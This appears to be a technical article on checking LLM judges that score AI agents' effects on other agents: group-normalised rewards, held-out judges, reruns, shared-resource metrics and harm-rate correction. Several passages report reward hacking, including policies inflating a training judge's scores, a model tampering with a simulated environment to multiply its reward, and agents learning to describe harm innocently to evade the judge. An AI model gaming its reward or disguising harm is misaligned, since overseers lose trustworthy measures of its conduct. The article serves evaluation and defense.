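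Agents trained with rankings from GPT-4o learned faster than agents trained with the usual team rewards and reached the best possible result, both in the rescue world and in a second world with two switches. In the two-switch world, agents trained with rankings from the small Llama-3.1 8B did not learn a useful policy. Agents trained there with rankings from a compressed 70B version did poorly with one ranking per pair but reached the best result with two.

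The researchers also took rankings based on human rules and flipped some at random. When 70% of the rankings were correct, training on a single set failed in the two-switch world, while training on four sets produced some useful policies. These errors were random, so the result doesn't show that the method would work with a judge that always overlooks the same harm.

Agents that stay still get a reward of zero. This makes inaction the baseline, so an assistant that waits to let another finish using a shared resource would earn nothing for waiting. The prompt for the two-switch world also includes an instruction to assume that the teammate will take the best action. A group-impact judge with that instruction would underestimate harm whenever other agents react badly.

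### When every attempt gets the same score

Consistent scores can also fail to teach anything. Many training programs use *group normalization*, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i has the reward R_i, the policy learns from its *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, worked out what happens to a judge's score in such a comparison. In their set-up, a planner writes out its reasoning and a second model, the executor, uses it to write a program or solve a math problem. Let q_i be the executor's chance of success with reasoning i, and q_0 its chance without any. The difference q_i − q_0 is the *uplift*. Half of the planner's reward comes from the executor's success, and the other half is the uplift multiplied by a score for the quality of the reasoning. If the judge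 gives every attempt the same score c, the expected reward is

½ · q_i + ½ · c · (q_i − q_0) = ½(1 + c) · q_i − ½ · c · q_0

The last term is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the mean removes it. The factor ½(1 + c) multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. What remains is

A_i = (q_i − mean q) / standard deviation of q

The judge's score has disappeared. Training proceeds exactly as if the executor's success were the only reward.

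This happened almost literally when the researchers used a prompted Qwen2.5-7B model as the judge. It gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. The table compares the resulting planners by the executor's average success on four coding benchmarks:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Executor's success only | 52.3% |
| Success, plus prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.5% |
| Success, plus trained scorer's score × uplift | 54.9% |

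The scorer learned from groups of one good piece of reasoning and several versions of it with small planted errors. On new math groups of the same kind, it ranked the good version above a flawed one 99% of the time. A developer could train a group-impact judge similarly, for example on demands of 4, 5, 6 and 8 units in the same congestion game.

The gaps in the table are small enough for chance to matter. Measuring uplift with five runs per side instead of three should be more accurate, but it lowered the average from 54.9% to 53.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that more averaging weakens the contrast between attempts, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop. The full method's advantage over training on success alone is more convincing because it appeared with three models on every coding and math benchmark in the main test.

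If the judge's score is the whole reward, an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. Nearly identical scores can be worse, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences that may be pure noise. For example, four attempts that score 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00 get advantages of about −1.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the same as attempts that score 0, 1, 1 and 1.

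Group-impact scores are prone to this problem because most actions harm nobody and should get the same score. Coarse scoring levels make it worse. For example, an agent that tried only demands of 6 and 8 units, which share a level in the illustrative rubric, would learn nothing from the judge. Training needs situations in which the agent's options affect others differently, and a scale fine enough to show the difference.

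### Fitting the judge to people first

Before training an agent on a judge's scores, a developer can adjust the judge's rubric until its verdicts match people's. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 931 attempts by phone-operating agents. They found that judges that agreed more with these verdicts also produced better agents when their scores were used as the training reward. The verdicts covered whether the agent had completed its task, not how it had affected others.

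*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case for group interaction. Its method, GUIDE, develops an AI facilitator that decides when to speak and what to say while groups of three people discuss a policy, divide money or choose a charity. The researchers first revised a judge's rubric by hand against the verdicts of 20 human annotators and reached a kappa of 0.70.

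A model wrote a playbook of rules for the facilitator, whose weights never changed, from recorded conversations, participants' feedback and the outcomes. After each revision, the judge compared the choices made under the new and previous playbooks without knowing which was which. The model kept the rules that had helped and revised or removed those that had done harm. The final version had 53 rules, many of them about when to stay silent.

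At 736 decision points in new conversations, the judge preferred this facilitator to one with expert-written instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. But the same judge had guided the revisions, so the win rate could partly reflect a playbook tailored to the judge's preferences. The researchers used this judge in every configuration they compared, so the comparisons don't show how much fitting the judge to people helped.

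A live study with 462 new conversations provides a more independent check:

| Measure | Expert instructions | Learned playbook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | under 0.001 |
| Comfort speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Groups with a valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |

The learned facilitator also spoke about 25% less. Friction clearly fell. The two measures of agreement got worse, though chance could explain both of those changes. The groups took part in separate studies, without random assignment, and participants in the second expected less of an AI facilitator from the start.

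Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a facilitator can win under the judge's scoring and still get weaker ratings from participants. One reason is that the judge assessed each decision separately. Staying silent may be the best choice at each of ten consecutive moments and still leave a group without help. A group-impact judge that scores one API request at a time would miss cumulative effects in the same way.

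A kappa calculated before training also measures agreement only on the behavior that people rated. Training changes the agents' behavior, and agreement can change with it, as it did between the two judges in Li and Shi's study. People should therefore label a fresh sample during training, not just at the start.

### Held-out judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies trained on a judge can learn to score higher with it without getting better at the task. When this happens, a developer who watches only that judge's scores will see what looks like steady progress.

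A second judge not used in training can reveal the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

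One judge may be stricter than another, so a gap between their scores is not itself evidence of reward hacking. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Even then, the second judge's errors may have changed as the answers changed, so people should check some of the cases where the judges disagree.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defense in which they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all attempts at a question. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion. Late in training on science questions, the largest model averaged 57.4% when half the criteria were ignored and 50.4% when all were used. Random omission slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, since the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would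 have kept its score of 67.5%, so using the second judge to decide when to stop is more valuable than random omission. A different judge should then assess the final model, because the second one has influenced which version the developer kept.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training judge against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel's unanimous consensus on each criterion is the reference verdict, which the paper treats as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. Because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, it can reveal that the judge applies the rubric badly but not that the rubric leaves out a harm.

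### Measured use and hard limits

Where a developer can measure part of the effect, the reward should use the measurement. The uplift that Han and colleagues calculate has the form of an externality. It is the change in the success of another model, the executor, compared with a baseline of receiving no reasoning. Multiplying the judge's quality score by uplift limits how much an inflated score can raise the reward. Even a perfect score adds nothing to the expected reward if the reasoning makes no difference to the executor, and a higher score increases the penalty if the reasoning lowers the executor's success. When the researchers instead added the quality score directly, without uplift, average success on the coding benchmarks was slightly lower than with no quality score.

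For the shared API, a script could read the provider's counter and lower an agent's reward for each request it makes above an equal share while other agents are waiting. The script should also count refused requests, since those trigger the throttling. An agent can still learn to move its load to a service where nobody counts requests, so the developer has to monitor total use of other services too.

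A penalty also leaves the agent free to commit a violation when the gain outweighs the penalty, which a hard limit would prevent. With five assistants and 60 requests a minute, the provider could process at most 12 from each and ignore the excess without throttling the others. The retrying assistant then couldn't get a larger share, however much a judge inflated its score. The drawback is wasted capacity, since 24 requests a minute go unused whenever two assistants are idle. The provider could lend that capacity to the active assistants and take it back when the idle ones resume.

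Such limits work for actions that a program can count or block, such as requests, spending and file access, but no program can block every edit that contradicts another agent's assumptions. A repository owner can instead require a reviewer to approve edits to files that other teams use, though this will delay some harmless edits.

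## Checking scores against measured effects

Human reviewers can miss the same harm that a language-model judge misses, even when they have every agent's log. In the five-agent congestion game, when one agent moves from 4 units to 8, the others lose nothing if they demand 3 units each, but lose 5.12 points in total if they demand 4 each. A reviewer who doesn't add up the demands will miss the difference.

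Comparing a judge's scores with directly measured effects is a stronger test than checking whether they agree with people's judgments. Researchers need an environment they can run twice from the same starting point, once with the action and once with the baseline action. They record every other agent's payoff and the state of the shared resource in both runs, then compare the difference between the runs with the judge's score.

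### Rerunning a team with one message changed

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, made such comparisons for teams of language-model agents that work by passing messages. Their method, C3, has four steps:

1. Restore the record of a run up to the point where one agent is about to write.
2. Have that agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task from each alternative, several times over.
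4. Average the final rewards for each alternative, then subtract the average for the other alternatives.

In the main test, one copy of the small model Qwen3-4B planned the solution to a math problem and a second copy wrote it out. The team's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At each of 100 test points, C3 ranked four alternative plans after finishing the task four times from each. The reference ranking came from 16 new runs per plan. The table shows how well each estimate matched the reference, with 1 for an identical order:

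| Estimate | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Learned critic, no runs | 0.29 |
| C3, 4 runs per plan | 0.69 |
| A second reference, 16 runs per plan | 0.73 |

In practice, 0.73 is the highest agreement that estimates from reruns can reach, because two references of the same length agree no better than that. A judge whose scores exactly matched every plan's true value could reach about √0.73, or 0.85, because only the reference would contain noise.

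The critic is a small text model trained, without written criteria, on 400 other decision points to predict a plan's average reward. Its 0.29 therefore doesn't show how well a judge prompted with a rubric would do. The same set-up could test such a judge by having it rank the four plans and comparing its ranking with the reference.

Such a test would need some changes to measure externalities. C3, like aristocrat utility, compares an action with what the agent usually does, so researchers would have to include their chosen baseline action among the alternatives. They would also have to record each agent's payoff separately, because the math team has only one shared reward. The correlations also leave out 21 of the 100 points because at least one of the estimates gave all four plans the same value. A test of group impact has to keep such cases to catch false alarms.

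Measuring a small effect takes many reruns. Suppose a burst of retries lowers another agent's chance of finishing from 90% to 80%. With four runs with the burst and four without, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.25, which is far too large to reveal a drop of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 100 runs of each.

Chen, Sun and colleagues found the same problem in longer chains of agents. They split the four runs of each opening message into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the messages alike. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It closely followed

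reliability = S / (S + 2N)

where S is the variance of the messages' true values and N is the variance that chance adds to a four-run average. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternatives barely differ and S is just 0.003. By this formula, it would take roughly 200 runs per message to match the reliability of the two-agent chain.

The method also requires that a run can be replayed. Everything that affects what happens next must be in the record, including tool results, stored memories and the choice of which agent acts next. Truly random parts can be drawn again, though this adds noise. If anything else affects the outcome, the rerun may measure the action's effect in a different situation. A live API doesn't meet this condition because its load and throttling depend on other customers. A test copy of the API with simulated customers would meet it,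 but the measured effects would be only as realistic as the simulation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also used C3's estimates as training rewards. With answers limited to 512 tokens, accuracy on 500 math problems reached 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other methods. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5%, and training with C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to fit answers within the limit.

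### Measures for a shared resource

The payoffs of a whole group can also provide a reference. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used four measures that earlier research had developed for social dilemmas. For N agents over H time steps, where R_i is agent i's total reward, they are:

- *Efficiency*, the group's reward per step: (1/H) · Σ_i R_i
- *Equality*, which is 1 when all agents earn the same: 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · Σ_i R_i)
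- *Sustainability*, the average time step at which agents collect rewards, which is low if the resource runs out early
- *Peace*, the average number of agents that no rival has knocked out of the game.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program to control ten agents and revised it three times. Between revisions, they received either the average reward alone or the reward and all four measures. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning it costs the cleaner a point. With the extra measures, Gemini's efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude's efficiency rose less, from 1.14 to 1.37. Each setting had only three runs, and Gemini's results with and without the measures overlapped. In a simpler apple-gathering game, the extra measures made almost no difference to efficiency.

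Gallego explains the gain in Cleanup by noting that having too few cleaners can produce the same reward as having too many. Sustainability falls when there are too few because the apples run out, and equality falls when there are too many because the cleaners give up reward while others eat. A single group-impact score can also fail to distinguish these cases, which is a reason to check a judge against several measures.

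However, none of these measures is enough on its own. In the gathering game, a simple learning program had the highest sustainability of any method, 508, but its efficiency was 0.77, compared with 4.59 for the best program. Collecting a few apples at a steady pace is enough for a high sustainability score. The paper also defines a measure of peace but leaves it out of the main results.

These measures describe a whole episode, so judging one action requires calculating them with and without that action. In the congestion game, when one agent moves from 4 units to 8 and the others stay at 4, total reward falls from 20 to 17.6 and equality falls from 1 to 0.82. Researchers still need the other agents' separate payoffs to calculate the externality, which neither figure measures.

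Agents must not be able to change the measurement. When Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, the model found five ways to tamper with the simulated environment. Some multiplied the reward by as much as 59 and also improved the social measures. The ordinary runs showed no sign of tampering.

*Draining the Energy Commons* adds a test of whether harm to a resource was avoidable. Its reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refills fastest when half full. The four agents together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it, and the researchers varied how fast it refills. They measured depletion by the *reserve gap*:

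reserve gap = average over rounds of max(0, S* − S_t) / S*

Here S_t is the reserve at the end of round t and S* is the level at which it refills fastest. If S* stays at 30 and the reserve ends half the rounds at 30 and half at 15, the gap is 0.25.

When the agents' needs were 20% above the fastest refill rate, the average gap was 0.39 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.46 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and 0.58 for Grok-4.3. The researchers then searched for the fixed policy that would serve all four agents best, weighting each round at 95% of the one before. That policy had a gap of zero, so the agents could have avoided the depletion. They could, for example, reduce flexible demand or add spare energy to the reserve.

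In a second calculation, each agent pursued only its own service. At the same 95% weight, the gap was again zero, but at 90% it was 0.58, close to Grok's result. Selfish goals alone therefore don't explain the depletion. The agents may have planned too few rounds ahead or misunderstood how the reserve refills, and *Draining the Energy Commons* doesn't determine which.

A check of a judge's scores can miss harm if it stops too early. The agents bought backup energy from the grid when the reserve fell short, and they made 93% to 99% of those purchases in the second half of the 24 rounds. A check that stopped after round 12 would have found almost no loss of service, although the reserve was already being depleted.

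The study scores the group's behavior over a whole run, so it doesn't measure the externality of any one request. To measure that, researchers could save the state of a run just before the request, replace the request with an equal share, and rerun the remaining rounds several times. The energy simulation follows known rules, so most of the noise in these reruns would come from the models.

### A test in the five-agent game

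The congestion game would make a cheaper first test, because a formula gives the answer without any reruns. The table shows the true externality of three demands, in points, with a severity of 1.6 and a baseline demand of 4:

| Demand of each other agent | Actor demands 2 | Actor demands 6 | Actor demands 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.56 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.56 | −5.12 |
| 6 | +2.56 | −2.56 | −5.12 |

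Researchers would describe each case to the judge in words and ask for the total effect on the other agents in points. They would withhold the payoff formula, since a judge that has it only needs to do arithmetic. Instead, a log of earlier rounds, with everyone's demands and payoffs, would let the judge work out how much each unit of overload reduces payoffs. Some logs should come from a game with a severity of 3, where the −5.12 becomes −9.6, to check that the judge uses the log instead of a general impression.

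The wording should vary while the numbers stay the same. One version could describe API requests and another water or electricity. In some versions the actor could be polite, or claim to have left capacity for others. The victims should vary too, in the ways suggested earlier for finding those a judge overlooks. The ordinary formula divides the loss equally, so researchers would have to change it to put all of it on one agent.

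Four results would be worth reporting:

- *Sign errors*, the share of cases in which the judge confuses harm, benefit and no effect.
- *Rank correlation*, which shows whether the judge puts the cases in the right order.
- *Slope*, the average change in the judge's estimate when the true effect changes by one point. A slope below 1 weakens the social weight.
- *Average error for each type of victim*, which would reveal a judge that overlooks late, thinly spread or unnamed losses.

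A judge can do well on some of these measures and still misjudge how actions affect others in the game. For example, suppose a rule uses only the actor's demand, predicting a loss of 1.28 points for each unit above 4 and a gain of 1.28 for each unit below. Across the twelve cases in the table, its rank correlation is 0.70, its slope is exactly 1, and its average error is only −0.43 points. Yet it gets the sign wrong in six cases, predicting a gain or loss where the true effect is zero. It would make an agent refuse spare capacity that nobody else needs. Researchers should therefore report results separately for busy and idle conditions, and compare any judge with this simple rule.

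If a judge passes, the next test is to replace the formula in Mumcu and Yilmaz's selection rule with the judge's estimates. Overload should then disappear at about the same social weight as with exact scores. None of the studies described here applies either test to a rubric judge.

Success in this game wouldn't show that a judge can predict harm from code edits, which follows no simple formula. FavorBench could test this, because its hidden tests already show which edits broke an absent team's service. A judge could read each edit without the test results and predict which ones did harm.

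### Changing only the effect or only the style

A correct judge should change its score when an action's effect changes and keep the same score when only the style changes. Most research on judges has tested only the second requirement, which a judge that always answers "harmless" would meet.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both requirements on scientific claims. Some edits made a claim exceed its evidence, for example by removing "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all of them. Others changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original checked whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed.

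The researchers asked seven judges for a score and set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the style edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, 94.5% of the style edits left the verdict unchanged, but only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the claim edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made the claim cover more cases (38.3%) than when it made the claim sound more certain (26.2%).

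The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and exaggerated claims differ from externalities. The strict cutoff also makes missed changes more likely. Still, the result shows that stable scores are not evidence that a judge detects what matters.

Style edits also need checking. The researchers had to drop both types of edit that lengthened sentences because the human reviewers disagreed about whether the added words changed the claim. Early versions added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a test of group impact, adding "please" to a request changes only the style, but adding "after checking the queue" gives the judge a new fact.

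The other half of the test is easy to run in the congestion game. In one pair of cases, the actor writes the same message and demands 8 units both times, but the others' demands rise from 3 units each to 4. The externality changes from 0 to −5.12, which can be calculated from the formula without human reviewers. In a second pair, the demands stay the same and only the tone of the message changes, so the score should not change.

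The existing labels can also reward style. On four public benchmarks of paired answers, Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a predictor that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. It picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and scored highest on the human votes in MT-Bench. The 79% to 85% agreement of the judges in *Reliability without Validity* is therefore less impressive than it looks, because surface features alone can be enough to reach 67%.

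*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free RAND tool that generates many such tests. It can reverse the correct verdict, change the layout, reword a response, make it longer or shorter, or submit the same item repeatedly. It can also edit an agent's transcript. One model plans which messages to change so that the transcript breaks the rubric, and another makes the edits. People then review the result, and they had to correct 14 of 16 transcripts edited to contain violations.

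On those 16 transcripts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave 14 correct verdicts and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 11. On another 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Opus gave 15 correct verdicts and Gemini gave 12. Opus may be too lenient and Gemini too strict, but differences of three transcripts could easily be due to chance. The other three benchmarks had only ten items for each test. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in spacing or indentation caused some of the largest drops in accuracy.

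For group impact, the most useful edits would change the other agents' records and leave the actor's transcript alone. In the API example, the provider's log would show throttling and four delayed assistants in one version, and spare capacity and no delays in the other. A judge that receives only the retrying assistant's log cannot pass this test if that log is the same in both versions.

### Correcting a harm rate

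Even an imperfect judge can help estimate how often agents do harm, if its error rates are known. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful actions, then

flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ

and therefore

θ = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

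Suppose the judge flags 20% of actions, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The corrected estimate of the share of harmful actions is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 actions, about 143 are harmful, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 harmless ones, which brings the total flagged to 200. The correction improves the estimate of how many actions are harmful, but it doesn't identify the 86 false alarms or the 29 harmful actions that the judge missed.

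The result depends heavily on the error rates, especially the FPR:

| True error rates | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.10 | 14.3% |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.05 | 20.0% |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.15 | 7.7% |
| TPR 0.7, FPR 0.10 | 16.7% |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.10 | 12.5% |

To estimate a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 to within 0.05, a developer needs about 140 actions known to be harmless. If the judge flags a smaller share of actions than its estimated FPR, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge flags harmful and harmless actions almost equally often, the formula's denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

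The formula also assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose training teaches agents to describe harmful actions more innocently, and the TPR falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the true harm rate stays at 14.3%. The judge now flags 14.3% of actions. A developer who still uses the old error rates would calculate a harm rate of 6.1% and conclude that training had cut harm by more than half.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when reliable labels are scarce. It combines a small set of actions labeled by both people and the judge with a much larger set labeled only by the judge. It then finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all these labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within ranges that the small set supports. For example, if the judge caught 16 of the 20 harmful actions in the small set, the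 standard setting would keep the TPR between about 0.67 and 0.87, and more human labels would narrow that range.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the restrictions lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all the data as one group. This is a useful but modest improvement, roughly what a developer would get from 10% more labels. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, and helped most when labels were scarce. For a shared API, separate rates for busy and quiet periods might be more useful, since a judge that relies mainly on request volume would raise most of its false alarms in quiet periods.

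If the ranges allowed for the judge's error rates exclude the true values, the estimate is biased, and collecting more of the judge's verdicts won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that errors in the false positive rate matter most when failures are rare, and harmful actions often are rare. The method also can't correct bad labels. If the labelers read only the actor's log, the corrected rate estimates how often such labelers would report harm, which may be far less often than harm occurs. Labels from reruns or hidden tests would avoid this problem.

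The method handles only yes-or-no labels. It would give the same 14.3% whether the other agents lost 0.32 points or 5.12 from each harmful action, so a developer who needs the total loss also has to measure how large the harm is in a sample of cases.
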